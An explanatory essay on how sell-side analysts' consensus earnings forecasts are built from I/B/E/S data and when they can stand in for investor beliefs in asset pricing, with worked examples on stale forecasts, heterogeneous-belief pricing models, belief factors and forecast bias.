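# Analysts' consensus forecasts as a measure of investor beliefs in asset pricing

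## What analysts forecast and how the consensus is calculated

Asset pricing is the branch of financial economics that studies why assets have the prices they do and why some earn more than others. Its theories depend on expectations, because the price of a share reflects the profits that investors think the company will make. Market data do not show those expectations directly, so researchers use the forecasts of sell-side analysts as a plentiful and cheap substitute. These analysts work at brokerages and banks and publish forecasts and ratings of companies for investors. The consensus forecast is the mean or median of the analysts' current forecasts for one company and one period. Journalists use the same number when they report that a company has "beaten expectations".

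### Analysts and what they publish

The "sell side" consists of firms that sell trading and research services. Their customers, such as pension funds and asset managers, make up the "buy side". *Analysts’ Forecasts* (Bradshaw, 2011) describes how sell-side analysts work. An analyst usually specialises in one industry and tends to cover its larger companies. The analyst studies financial statements, industry figures and economic data, values the shares and recommends buying or selling them. Clients get the results through written reports, morning notes, presentations, and meetings that analysts arrange between big investors and company managers.

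Clients pay for analysts' forecasts and other services together, through trading commissions or research fees, so an analyst's income does not depend only on accurate forecasts. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), in *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, surveyed 365 analysts, who ranked industry knowledge as the most important determinant of their pay and also cited broker votes, a measure of client satisfaction. Banks that hope to win underwriting work from a company also have a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts for it.

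Researchers mostly get the forecasts from I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, a database that now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). According to LSEG's *Broker Estimates*, the database draws on more than 18,000 analysts at over 950 firms, covers about 22,000 companies and goes back to 1976 for the United States.

The most common forecast is of earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit for a period divided by its number of shares. An analyst typically forecasts several periods at once. According to its 1998 user guide, I/B/E/S has room for forecasts of up to five fiscal years and four quarters, plus a long-term growth forecast (LTG) of yearly earnings growth over roughly the next three to five years. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a study of forecasts one to three years ahead, notes that most brokers issue near-term forecasts and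 fewer issue longer-term ones.

Analysts also publish share ratings and target prices, which are the prices they expect shares to reach, usually within twelve months. Brokerages use different words for their ratings, so the provider puts them on a common scale, which Fidelity's *I/B/E/S Estimates from Refinitiv* sets out: 1 for strong buy, 2 for buy, 3 for hold, 4 for underperform and 5 for sell. Each brokerage decides how its labels map onto the five points. The provider then takes the arithmetic mean, which falls when ratings improve. For example, ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 average 2.2, which is in the "outperform" band.

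### From separate forecasts to one number

Ling (2025), in *LSEG I/B/E/S via WRDS*, a training course for university users, defines the consensus as the average of all analysts' estimates for a given company and period, subject to exclusion rules. Most of the difficulty lies in the exclusion rules. The averaging is simple: with $N$ remaining forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the mean is

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i .$$

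The median is the middle forecast when they are ranked by size, or the average of the middle two when $N$ is even. Refinitiv, through which LSEG acquired I/B/E/S, computes both the mean and the median, according to Stockopedia's *About our estimates data*. FactSet, a rival provider, usually gives a median of the last 100 days' estimates, according to Infront Analytics' *Number of Estimates* (2024). Two services can therefore show different consensus figures for the same company on the same day.

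A hypothetical example shows how much the choices matter. Five analysts cover a company. In early March the company warns that its profits will disappoint, and within a week four of the analysts publish new forecasts for the year of $2.00, $2.05, $2.10 and $2.15 per share. The database still holds the fifth analyst's November forecast of $2.90, which is stale, meaning it has not been updated after a material event. The company eventually earns $2.12 per share. The forecast error is actual earnings minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error.

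| | All five forecasts | Without the stale forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2.24 | $2.075 |
| Median | $2.10 | $2.075 |
| Standard deviation | $0.37 | $0.06 |
| Forecast error, using the mean | −$0.12 | +$0.045 |
| Forecast error, using the median | +$0.02 | +$0.045 |

If the provider uses the mean, one stale forecast makes earnings that slightly beat the consensus appear to miss it. The median hardly changes. The standard deviation, a common measure of disagreement, is about six times as large with the stale forecast as without it, although the four analysts with current forecasts nearly agree. Deleting the stale forecast can also mislead anyone who studies forecast revisions, the changes in a forecast for the same company and period between two dates. When the provider removes the November figure, the mean falls by 16.5 cents, or 7%, on a day when no analyst has changed a forecast.

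When fewer analysts cover a company, each one can move the mean more. Guedj and Bouchaud (2018), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, counted an average of about eleven analysts per US company in data for 1987 to 2004, and about sixteen for companies in the S&P index of large companies. The consensus for a small company may be based on only one or two analysts, according to Stockopedia.

Data providers have rules for handling stale forecasts. According to Stockopedia, Refinitiv reviews every estimate older than 100 days. After a profit warning, a merger or an unexpected result, it also drops the old estimates once analysts start revising their forecasts, but keeps those from analysts who had already anticipated the event.

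I/B/E/S has not always followed its rules strictly. Kaplan, Martin and Xie (2021) found in *Truncating Optimism* that it removed 6% of one-quarter-ahead earnings forecasts before calculating the consensus. It removed at least one forecast in 23% of company-quarters, and 16% of the forecasts in those company-quarters. They also report in *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that I/B/E/S kept about half of the stale estimates it had promised in its marketing material to remove. I/B/E/S told them that it judged the quality of estimates subjectively, and it took input from the companies, which benefit from a consensus low enough to beat. It removed optimistic forecasts more often than pessimistic ones, and was about ten times as likely to remove an optimistic forecast when doing so allowed the company to meet or beat the consensus.

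Oddly, this made the consensus more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues think that companies mostly drew attention to optimistic forecasts that were poor anyway. The change helps users who want to predict next quarter's earnings, but it is less clearly an improvement for researchers who want to know what investors believed, since some investors may have read the optimistic reports and bought the shares.

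The same doubt applies to other refinements, because a more accurate average may not be a better measure of investors' beliefs. LSEG sells a "SmartEstimate", which gives more weight to recent forecasts by analysts with good records, and advertises it as more accurate than the consensus (*I/B/E/S Real-Time*, 2024). Older research that Bradshaw reviews makes this plausible. O'Brien found in 1988 that the most recent single forecast was more accurate than the consensus, and Brown found in 1991 that the consensus improves when its older forecasts are dropped. But O'Brien also found that analysts' forecasts, though more accurate than those from statistical models of past earnings, were no more strongly associated with stock returns. Fried and Givoly (1982) and others found that more accurate forecasts generally were more closely associated with returns.

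Agreement among forecasts does not guarantee their quality either. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) shows that equally outdated forecasts can converge on similar long-run figures while uncertainty about the company's present condition remains high. If all five analysts in the example had missed the profit warning, their forecasts might have clustered around $2.90.

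Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building their own average. I/B/E/S supplies its history as a summary file and a detail file. VU Amsterdam's library guide describes the summary file as a monthly snapshot of the consensus, while the detail file contains individual forecasts. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), a test of language models as earnings forecasters, uses the detail file and takes the mean of individual forecasts from before a company's regulatory filing. Ling distinguishes the day an analyst issued a forecast from the day LSEG recorded it, and a researcher who tests a trading rule with forecasts that investors could not yet have seen introduces look-ahead bias. The detail file also changes over time as brokerages and the provider add or withdraw old forecasts, so two downloads made years apart can contain different histories of the same company.

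### Share splits and definitions of earnings

In a two-for-one split, a company replaces each share with two, which halves earnings per share. A forecast of $2.10 made before the split is equivalent to $1.05 after it. In its standard files, I/B/E/S therefore restates the whole history in terms of today's shares.

The restatement introduces errors when the provider rounds the results. If a company earned 11 cents per share against a consensus of 10 cents and later split its shares eight for one, the restated figures are 1.375 and 1.25 cents. Both round to 1 cent, so the company seems only to have met the forecast it beat. *The impact of split adjusting and rounding on analysts' forecast error calculations* explains that these errors are systematic because companies that do well split their shares more often, which concentrates the errors among them. Many researchers therefore start from unadjusted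 forecasts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* starts from these and takes its adjustment factors from CRSP, a standard database of US share prices.

A second mismatch is that US companies report earnings under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), while analysts mostly forecast an adjusted figure, often called "Street" earnings, that leaves out items they consider unusual or temporary. Bradshaw and Sloan (2002), in *GAAP versus The Street*, found that over the previous 20 years the two figures had come to differ much more often and by much larger amounts. I/B/E/S uses the basis that most of a company's analysts use. Its policy is to exclude forecasts on any other basis, and it adjusts the reported result to match, as LSEG's *IBES Actuals* describes.

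Suppose the invented company also closed a factory at a cost of 30 cents per share, which its analysts had left out of their forecasts. GAAP earnings are then $1.82 and Street earnings $2.12. Against the up-to-date consensus of $2.075, the GAAP figure implies a miss of about 26 cents, but only because the forecast and the outcome use different definitions of earnings. A researcher can use either definition as long as both figures share it. Quantpedia's *Valuing Stocks With Earnings* summarises an argument by Hillenbrand and McCarthy (2024) that Street earnings carry more information about a company's future because they exclude transitory items. The weakness of the Street definition is that someone must decide which items are transitory. Some companies restructure so regularly that the cost is hardly exceptional, and analysts then disagree about whether to count it.

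### Why researchers want measured beliefs

Academics first used these forecasts in accounting research on how share prices respond to news in earnings announcements. To measure the news, researchers needed a figure for what investors had expected. They initially took it from statistical models of past earnings, but analysts' forecasts gradually replaced the models. Bradshaw notes that Fried and Givoly often get the credit for settling the choice between the two, with a sample of 100 forecasts a year for 1969 to 1979.

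Asset pricing research that uses analysts' forecasts relies on a few standard terms. The excess return on a share is its return minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. The cross-section of returns is the pattern of differences in return between shares over the same period. To test whether a signal explains these differences, researchers often form a long-short portfolio by buying the shares that rank highest on the signal and selling short those that rank lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. Any profit might simply be a reward for risk, so researchers check it with a factor model, which explains returns by exposure to a few common sources of return, such as the market, company size and value (how cheap a share is relative to the company's fundamentals). Alpha is the average return that the factor model leaves unexplained.

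All of this works with realised returns, and a realised return has two parts:

$$\text{realised return} = \text{return investors expected} + \text{surprise}.$$

Researchers observe only the sum of the return investors expected and the surprise. They usually assume that investors make no systematic mistakes, so that surprises cancel out over a long sample and the average return reveals what investors expected. That expected return includes the risk premium, the extra return investors require for bearing risk. If investors err persistently in one direction, the surprises do not cancel. For example, if fast-growing companies return 4% a year less than slow-growing ones for thirty years, investors may have thought the fast growers safer and accepted a lower return, or they may have expected equal returns and paid for growth that never arrived. Returns alone cannot show which explanation is right,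 so a test of whether returns reward risk is also a test of an assumption about beliefs. Forecasts at least allow a researcher to check whether the expected growth was too high.

Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) argue for surveys in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* because economists who infer expectations from behaviour have to make strong assumptions about how people form beliefs and what they prefer. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) put survey forecasts of the earnings of S&P 500 companies into a standard valuation model, held the discount rate (the return investors require) constant, and could explain a significant part of the stock market's apparently excessive volatility. However, Giglio and colleagues classify I/B/E/S as a survey of equity analysts, whose beliefs may differ from those of investors.

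### Three claims about the consensus

The consensus can measure investors' beliefs without predicting returns, and it can predict returns without being a sufficient statistic, which would mean that no other information improves the prediction.

If every investor in the invented company expects earnings of $2.075, as the analysts do, the consensus measures investors' beliefs perfectly. Even so, it would not help anyone pick shares that will beat the others if such forecasts are right on average, prices already reflect them, and all shares are equally risky.

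If prices take a month to absorb analysts' revisions, shares with upward revisions outperform during that month. The consensus then predicts returns because investors have not yet caught up with the analysts, so its success is evidence that the two groups hold different beliefs. If cheap shares also return 1% more over the month than expensive shares with the same forecasts and revisions, the consensus still predicts returns, but it is not sufficient, because adding prices improves the prediction.

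The published evidence is mixed. In their survey *Analysts' Forecasts and Asset Pricing*, Kothari, So and Verdi (2016) conclude that forecasts bring prices into line with the expectations they contain, which suggests that investors pay attention to them. They also conclude that the market seems to underreact to the information in forecasts and does not fully filter out their predictable biases. If so, investors move only part of the way towards the analysts' view and share some of their mistakes. The consensus would then be a partial measure of beliefs, and the part it misses could be a source of predictable returns. Kothari and colleagues thought forecasts useful for estimating the returns that investors expect, but found the evidence scarce.

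Sufficiency is a much stronger claim than anything in that survey. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) introduces a model based on it, the Consensus-Bottleneck Asset Pricing Model (CB-APM), a neural network that predicts returns only through estimates of analyst consensus. The paper uses "consensus" more broadly than usual, listing nine analyst consensus variables that include revisions of EPS forecasts, changes in recommendations and the dispersion of forecasts. So even if the network succeeded completely, that would not mean the average forecast is sufficient by itself.

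## When an average forecast can stand in for investors' beliefs

Write $R$ for a share's excess return over the coming period, $C$ for today's consensus, and $I$ for everything else that anyone could know today, including the share's price. The consensus is a sufficient statistic for expected returns if

$$E[R \mid C, I] = E[R \mid C].$$

A forecaster who already knows $C$ would then predict the same return after learning anything else. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* builds a version of this condition into the CB-APM.

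The condition can hold even if forecasts are inaccurate. If every consensus figure were exactly 10% too high, users could divide by 1.1 and lose no information. The condition also holds if nobody can predict returns at all, because both sides then equal the same constant and any variable, even a coin toss, counts as sufficient. But a consensus that contained everything known about profits could still fail, because returns also depend on the price paid.

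### How beliefs enter a price

A small model shows what else matters. Investors trade a share today, and it pays an uncertain amount $D$ tomorrow. They can also hold a safe asset that pays no interest. Investor $i$ expects a payoff of $m_i$ on average. Everyone agrees that the payoff follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, so they disagree only about its mean. Each investor also has a risk tolerance $\tau_i$, measured in dollars, and a standard form of preferences (exponential utility) under which tolerance does not change with wealth. An investor who buys $x_i$ shares at price $P$ then maximises

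$$x_i(m_i - P) - \frac{\sigma^2 x_i^2}{2\tau_i}.$$

The first term is the profit the investor expects, and the second is a penalty for risk that grows with the square of the position. The best position is

$$x_i = \frac{\tau_i (m_i - P)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The price must make these positions add up to the number of shares that exist, $Q$. Adding them and solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_i \tau_i m_i}{\sum_i \tau_i}}_{\text{weighted mean belief}} - \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 Q}{\sum_i \tau_i}}_{\text{risk discount}}.$$

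The price reflects an average of investors' beliefs, but those who tolerate more risk get more weight in that average because they take larger positions on the same opinion.

Suppose there are two investors. The optimist expects a payoff of $110 and has a risk tolerance of $3,000. The pessimist expects $90 and has a risk tolerance of $1,000. Their average belief, weighted by risk tolerance, is $(3 \times 110 + 1 \times 90)/4 = 105$. With 50 shares outstanding and a payoff standard deviation of $20, the risk discount is $400 \times 50/4{,}000 = 5$, so the price is $100. The optimist buys 75 shares and the pessimist sells 25 short, assuming nothing limits short selling.

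Now suppose the true mean payoff is $102. A buyer at $100 gains $2 on average, which has two parts:

$$\underbrace{102 - 100}_{\text{expected gain}} = \underbrace{(102 - 105)}_{\text{belief error}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{risk premium}} = -3 + 5.$$

Investors think they are earning $5 a share for bearing risk, but they lose $3 of it to their own optimism.

Even in this simple market, a researcher could not calculate the expected return from the weighted belief alone. With the belief still at 105, the expected gain would be $5 if the true mean were also 105. It would be $6 if the true mean stayed at 102 but the share were riskier, with a discount of $9 and a price of $96. A researcher who also knew the price could calculate the discount, but not the belief error. The consensus would be sufficient only if it alone could predict the sum of the error and the premium.

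A real consensus is also an unweighted average. If two analysts faithfully reported the two investors' views, their mean forecast would be $100. That forecast would look $2 too pessimistic against the true mean of $102, although the price reflects a belief that is $3 too optimistic. It would also equal the price, so investors would seem to want no reward for risk. Simple averaging would therefore reverse the sign of the error and hide the risk premium.

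The same split works for percentage returns. Adam and Nagel (2022), in *Expectations Data in Asset Pricing*, derive it for investors who share one belief. With $R_D$ for the share's total return, $R_f$ for the safe return and $E^m$ for investors' expectation, it reads

$$E[R_D] - R_f = \left(E^m[R_D] - R_f\right) + \frac{E[D] - E^m[D]}{P}.$$

With a shared belief of 105, this becomes 2% = 5% − 3%. The 2% is the average excess return that a researcher can estimate from past data, and the 5% is the premium that investors think they will earn.

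Adam and Nagel also point out that a change in optimism over time affects expected returns differently from a difference in optimism between people. If both investors in the example raised their forecasts by $10, the price would rise by $10 and neither would expect a larger gain than before. But at any one moment, the optimist expects to gain $10 a share and the pessimist expects the share to lose $10, so the gains they expect differ by as much as their payoff forecasts. A survey might therefore find that people with higher profit forecasts also expect higher returns, but this would not show that expected returns rise when the consensus does.

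The weights can also change as investors gain and lose wealth. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Asset Prices, and Business Cycles* (Bigio, Silva and Zilberman, 2026), prices depend on a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. If the share in the example pays $120, the optimist makes $1,500 and the pessimist loses $500. Under exponential utility, these gains and losses don't affect the weights. Under logarithmic utility, where risk tolerance rises in proportion to wealth, the optimist's belief would have more weight in the next price, even though neither investor's forecast, and so the consensus, had changed. Bigio and colleagues find that this effect builds up when some investors extrapolate from recent growth. A long boom makes these investors rich, and when the economy turns down they become the most pessimistic while still holding much of the wealth.

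### A correction for disagreement

Economists often replace many investors with one representative investor whose choices would produce the same prices. According to *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2026), this works without adjustment when investors have logarithmic utility, and the representative investor's belief is then a weighted average of the individual beliefs. It also works for exponential utility in a one-period market, like the one above, but requires a correction when the market runs over several dates.

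Jouini and Napp (2007), in *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, derive such a correction for a general market in which investors can insure against every outcome. In the classical cases, the representative belief is again an average weighted by risk tolerance, but the representative investor also needs an extra discount factor that depends on how widely beliefs differ.

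The two-investor example shows where the factor comes from. Let the investors also choose how much to consume today, so that the market has to set a price for money tomorrow. Under exponential utility, their beliefs combine as a weighted geometric mean of probabilities, with weights $w_i = \tau_i/\sum_j \tau_j$. For two normal distributions with the same variance, that mean is

$$\prod_i p_i(D)^{w_i} = e^{-V/2\sigma^2}\,\bar p(D), \qquad V = \sum_i w_i (m_i - \bar m)^2,$$

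where $\bar p$ is a normal distribution centred on the weighted belief $\bar m = 105$. The spread $V$ is $0.75 \times 5^2 + 0.25 \times 15^2 = 75$, so the factor in front is $e^{-75/800}$, or about 0.91. One investor who expected 105 would reproduce this market only by also valuing every future payoff about 9% less. If the two investors agreed on 105, the factor would be 1.

Two markets can therefore have the same average belief but different prices because investors disagree more in one of them. Jouini and Napp construct cases in which disagreement raises risk premia and lowers the safe interest rate. A researcher who knew only the average would probably attribute the higher premium to greater risk or greater aversion to it. Norman does without the corrective discount factor by giving the representative investor an aversion to ambiguity, meaning a dislike of not knowing the odds. Disagreement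 still affects prices, but through the representative investor's caution.

### Private information lost in the mean

If analysts base their forecasts partly on the same information, the mean forecast is a poor summary of what they know. *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* (Kim, Lim and Shaw, 2001) shows that the mean gives too much weight to the information analysts share and too little to what each has found out privately.

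Take nine analysts who forecast a company's earnings. All nine see one common signal $c$, such as the company's own guidance. Analyst $i$ also has a private signal $p_i$, perhaps from talking to a supplier. Each signal equals the true figure plus an independent error, and all are equally precise. With nothing else to go on, each analyst sensibly gives the two signals equal weight, so the mean forecast is

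$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{c + p_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2}c + \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{9} p_i .$$

The common signal gets a weight of 1/2 and each private signal gets 1/18. But the ten signals are equally good, so the best forecast would give each of them 1/10. The mean counts the error in the common signal nine times, while the private errors largely cancel. If each signal has an error with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the standard deviation of the forecast error is about 5.3 cents for the mean and about 3.2 cents for the best forecast. However many analysts there were, the common signal would keep its weight of 1/2, so the standard deviation of the mean's error would never fall below 5 cents.

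Each of these analysts makes the best possible forecast from two signals, without bias or carelessness. The loss comes from averaging their forecasts.

Kim and colleagues also show that adding a positive multiple of the latest change in the mean recovers some of the lost information. Suppose the common signal arrives first and points to $2.00, so everyone forecasts that amount. The private signals then arrive and average $2.20. The mean forecast rises to $2.10, but the best forecast is $0.1 \times 2.00 + 0.9 \times 2.20 = 2.18$. Adding 80% of the revision to the new mean gives the best forecast, since $2.10 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 2.18$. The consensus is thus not sufficient even for predicting earnings, because its recent history improves the forecast.

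Whether this makes the consensus a bad measure of beliefs depends on how investors use it. If they worked out the $2.18 themselves, the consensus would understate their expectations, but if they adopt the published $2.10, it measures their beliefs exactly, including the error. *Lured by the Consensus* (2014) supports the second possibility, finding that investors react to the consensus and not to the more accurate forecasts of better analysts. The gap between the two therefore helps predict earnings surprises.

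### Forecasting other investors' forecasts

An investor who plans to sell next month cares less about what a company is worth than about what buyers will pay then, and those buyers will make a similar guess about the buyers after them. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) turned the comparison into a model in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*.

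One person's expectations obey the law of iterated expectations: what I expect today to expect tomorrow is simply what I expect today. Average expectations generally do not obey it when people have different information. Suppose that everyone sees a public signal $y$ about a share's value $\theta$, with precision $\alpha$ (precision is one over the variance). Each person also sees a private signal with precision $\beta$, and the errors in the private signals cancel across a large crowd. The average expectation of $\theta$ is then a mixture of $y$ and $\theta$. Guessing that average, and then guessing the average guess, gives after $k$ rounds

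$$\bar E^{\,k}(\theta) = \left[1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{k}\right] y + \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{k}\theta .$$

The weight on the true value shrinks with each round because people know that everyone else has seen the public signal, which makes it a better guide to others' opinions than their own private information.

Suppose the public signal is $100, the true value is $120, and public and private signals are equally precise. Investors' average estimate of the value is then $110, which a survey would correctly measure as the consensus. But if each price is the average expectation of the next one and three rounds remain before the payoff, the price is only $102.50. It rises to $105 with two rounds left and $110 with one, and then the share pays $120. A researcher who compared the consensus with the $102.50 price might call the $7.50 gap a risk discount, even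 though the calculation includes no reward for risk.

In this simple version, nobody learns anything over time. The full model of Allen and colleagues has risk-averse traders who hold the share for one period and learn from past prices, while random changes in supply stop prices from revealing everything. The average price path still differs from the consensus about value, and prices respond more slowly than that consensus to changes in value. These results depend heavily on the traders' short horizons. Allen and colleagues argue that longer-lived investors would also care about short-run prices if they wanted to smooth their spending, and that professional fund managers often have short horizons for other reasons.

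This effect adds to the one that Kim and colleagues describe. If the signals are equally precise, the public signal has a weight of 1/2 in the average forecast, which is already too much, and 7/8 in the price with three rounds to go.

### When mistaken beliefs look like risk

The $2 gain in the two-investor market came partly from a mistake and partly from a reward for risk. Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018) argue in *Interpreting Factor Models* that mistaken beliefs, like rewards for risk, can produce returns that line up with exposure to common factors. In their view, a factor model therefore cannot separate the two in real data by treating those returns as rewards for risk and the rest as the result of mistakes.

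The argument depends on arbitrageurs, investors with sounder beliefs who trade against other people's mistakes. Suppose an arbitrageur finds 100 underpriced shares, each with an expected excess return of 2% and a standard deviation of 20%. If the shares move independently, an equally weighted portfolio of all 100 still has an expected excess return of 2%, but its standard deviation falls to 2%. Its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the standard deviation, is 1, compared with 0.1 for a single share. Arbitrageurs will buy until the mispricing is nearly gone. If the shares instead have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, perhaps because they all belong to slow-growing companies, the portfolio's standard deviation is about 14% and its Sharpe ratio is only 0.14. Arbitrageurs will then buy much less, and much of the mispricing will survive.

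The surviving mistakes therefore mostly affect groups of shares that rise and fall together. A factor model that includes the group's common movement will explain the returns and leave little alpha, even if mistaken beliefs caused every difference in expected returns. The economist John Cochrane asked in 2011 why shares that investors misjudge should all move together the next month. Kozak and colleagues reply that if the shares did not move together, arbitrageurs would already have removed the mispricing. They also find that a few purely statistical factors, extracted from the way returns move together, explain average returns about as well as the popular factor models do. A factor model's good fit is thus weak evidence for any particular explanation of why investors demand those returns.

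Changes in beliefs can also be a source of risk. If the weighted belief in the two-investor market might be 95 or 115 tomorrow, anyone who buys today and sells tomorrow could gain or lose $10, even with no news about profits. If investors become more optimistic or pessimistic about many companies at once, holding shares in more companies does not remove this risk, and investors may want a premium for bearing it. This common movement, together with any premium for it, is belief-driven risk.

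Measured expectations vary enough to matter. Bigio and colleagues calculate that the variance of analysts' expectations of dividend growth over the next year is 83% of the variance of actual dividend growth, compared with 5% for forecasts from a simple statistical model.

Wang (2018), in *Investors' Subjective Beliefs and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, looks for the premium directly. Wang compares professional forecasts of eleven economic series with those of a statistical model that draws on 135 series, and treats the differences as a measure of distorted beliefs. Two common factors, one mostly about inflation and the other about output and jobs, account for 40% of the variation in these differences. Across eight groups of share portfolios, exposure to the two factors explains between 36% and 66% of the differences in average excess returns, and portfolios that move more with the inflation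 factor earn more. However, the gaps between the forecasts and the model measure distorted beliefs only if the forecasters know no more than the model. Wang tests for an information gap and finds none, but most of the forecasts concern the previous month's figures just before their release, when private knowledge could easily help. And as Kozak and colleagues argue, a factor can fit average returns well without being the reason for them.

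### The subjective belief factor

A more exact way to put beliefs into a pricing model is to treat a mistaken expectation as a correct calculation with the wrong probabilities. Cui, De la O and Myers (2024), in *The Subjective Belief Factor*, define a variable $S$ that converts true probabilities into the ones people seem to use. For any quantity $X$,

$$E^*[X] = E[S X], \qquad E[S] = 1,$$

where $E^*$ is what people expect and $E$ is the expectation under the true probabilities. People overweight outcomes where $S$ is above 1 and underweight those where it is below 1.

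Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, and a share pays $120 in a boom and $80 in a slump. The true mean is $100. For an investor who thinks a boom has a 60% chance, the ratio of believed to true probability, $S$, is 1.2 in booms and 0.8 in slumps, so the investor expects $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 120 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 80 = 104$. If unemployment is 4% in booms and 8% in slumps, the same $S$ also explains why this investor expects 5.6% when the true mean is 6%. Such an $S$ exists whenever people's expectations are coherent, which roughly means that the expected total of two quantities equals the sum of what people expect of each. Forecasters do not have to agree, since the average of their individual values of $S$ reproduces their consensus forecast for every variable.

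If returns and both factors follow log-normal distributions, an asset's average excess return splits into two parts:

$$\log E[R^e] = \mathrm{Cov}(-s, r^e) + \mathrm{Cov}(-\tilde m, r^e).$$

Here $R^e$ is the asset's return divided by the safe return, $r^e$ is its logarithm, $s$ is the logarithm of the belief factor, and $\tilde m$ is the logarithm of a factor for how much investors value an extra dollar in each outcome. An asset earns a high average return if it tends to pay off in outcomes whose probability investors underestimate, or in outcomes where they need the money least. The two parts remain separate even if beliefs and preferences move together, because the formula measures the size of each effect, not just whether they are correlated.

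Cui and colleagues estimate $S$ from consensus forecasts of only two variables, US economic growth and the Treasury bill rate, for 1981 to 2022. $S$ accounts for 47% of the variation in forecasters' biases across 15 economic variables. Its correlation with biases in forecasts of nine interest rates from a different survey, none of which they used to estimate it, averages 0.74.

They then apply it to 176 known patterns in share returns, which they sort into 22 categories. Across these patterns, the belief part accounts for 56% of the differences in average excess returns, or 73% when categories with more patterns count for more. It accounts for 93% of the return on a strategy based on companies issuing and repurchasing their own shares. It explains none of the return on a strategy that buys companies after good earnings surprises and sells them after bad ones, which is plausible for a factor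 built from one-year forecasts. For the tendency of small companies to outperform large ones, the belief part is several times larger than the return it should explain. Either small companies carry a negative risk premium, which would be strange, or the estimate is very inaccurate.

These estimates come from economists' forecasts of the whole economy, so they do not test analysts' forecasts for individual companies. The weights also matter. In the two-investor market, an equal average of beliefs gives a consensus of $100 at a price of $100. The method would then attribute the whole gain of $2 to pessimism and none of it to risk, because the difference in weights becomes part of the factor for preferences. Cui and colleagues note that a researcher can weight the average by wealth or anything else, but the researcher first has to know the weights.

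### Evidence that could tell beliefs from risk

Prices and returns alone cannot settle the matter. In the two-investor market a researcher observes a price of $100 and, over many repetitions, an average payoff of $102. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Weighted belief | Risk discount | Average forecast error | Gain investors expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for risk only | $102 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
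| Optimism and a reward for risk | $105 | $5 | −$3 | $5 |
| Pessimism only | $100 | $0 | +$2 | $0 |

The explanations differ in the last two columns, both of which require asking people what they expect. If the gain is purely a reward for risk, forecasts are right on average and investors know they are earning a premium, whereas if it comes from pessimism, forecasts are too low and the gain surprises investors. To show that beliefs are biased, the errors have to be predictable from information available at the time, since a run of bad luck could also produce errors that show up only in hindsight. Shares with larger predictable errors should also have correspondingly higher or lower returns.

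The forecasts must also come from people whose trades affect the price. Records of what each forecaster owns would help, because a researcher could weight the forecasts by money at stake and check whether people act on their beliefs.

Beutel and Weber (2025), in *Beliefs and Portfolios*, changed beliefs experimentally by giving randomly chosen people information relevant to share returns, and measured how their expectations shifted. People overreacted, and their response to the ratio of share prices to earnings was the opposite of what most academics would recommend. But they adjusted a hypothetical portfolio about as much as a standard model of portfolio choice implies for someone with their beliefs. This supports treating stated beliefs as a cause of demand, although it is easier to move hypothetical money than real money.

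Real investors may respond less to their beliefs. *Insensitive Investors* shows in theory that when investors act only weakly on their beliefs, basic tests of asset pricing become badly biased, and expected returns can even seem to fall as risk rises. In the two-investor market, suppose each investor trades on only half the difference between their forecast and $100. The optimist then trades as if expecting $105 and the pessimist as if expecting $95, and the price falls to $97.50. A perfect survey would still report a weighted belief of $105, so a researcher who subtracted the price would estimate the risk discount at $7.50 when it is really $5.

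## How analysts' forecasts are biased

A consensus forecast can be wrong because analysts are too optimistic on average, because they revise their forecasts too little or too much when news arrives, or because the forecasts contain noise. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, define bias as systematic mistakes and noise as unsystematic ones, so optimism and a wrong response to news are both forms of bias.

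Researchers handle different forecast errors in different ways. If an analyst's forecasts are always 10 cents too high, a researcher can subtract 10 cents. If an analyst adjusts by only half as much as the news justifies, the forecasts may be right on average, and the correction depends on the latest revision. Noise follows no pattern, so a researcher can only average it out over many analysts or give the forecast less weight.

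### Optimism shrinks as the announcement approaches

In their data for 1987 to 2004, Guedj and Bouchaud found that the consensus forecast exceeded actual earnings by about 60% on average a year before the announcement and by 10% a month before. Eleven months ahead, a forecast that simply repeated last year's earnings was about as accurate as the consensus and less biased. Analysts were more optimistic about smaller companies. Their optimism was strong in the early 1990s, nearly disappeared in 1993–95 and returned during the internet bubble.

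*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) repeats the analysis for US companies with at least ten analysts between 2012 and 2019. Forecasts were still too high on average, and the gap between forecasts and results still narrowed as the announcement approached.

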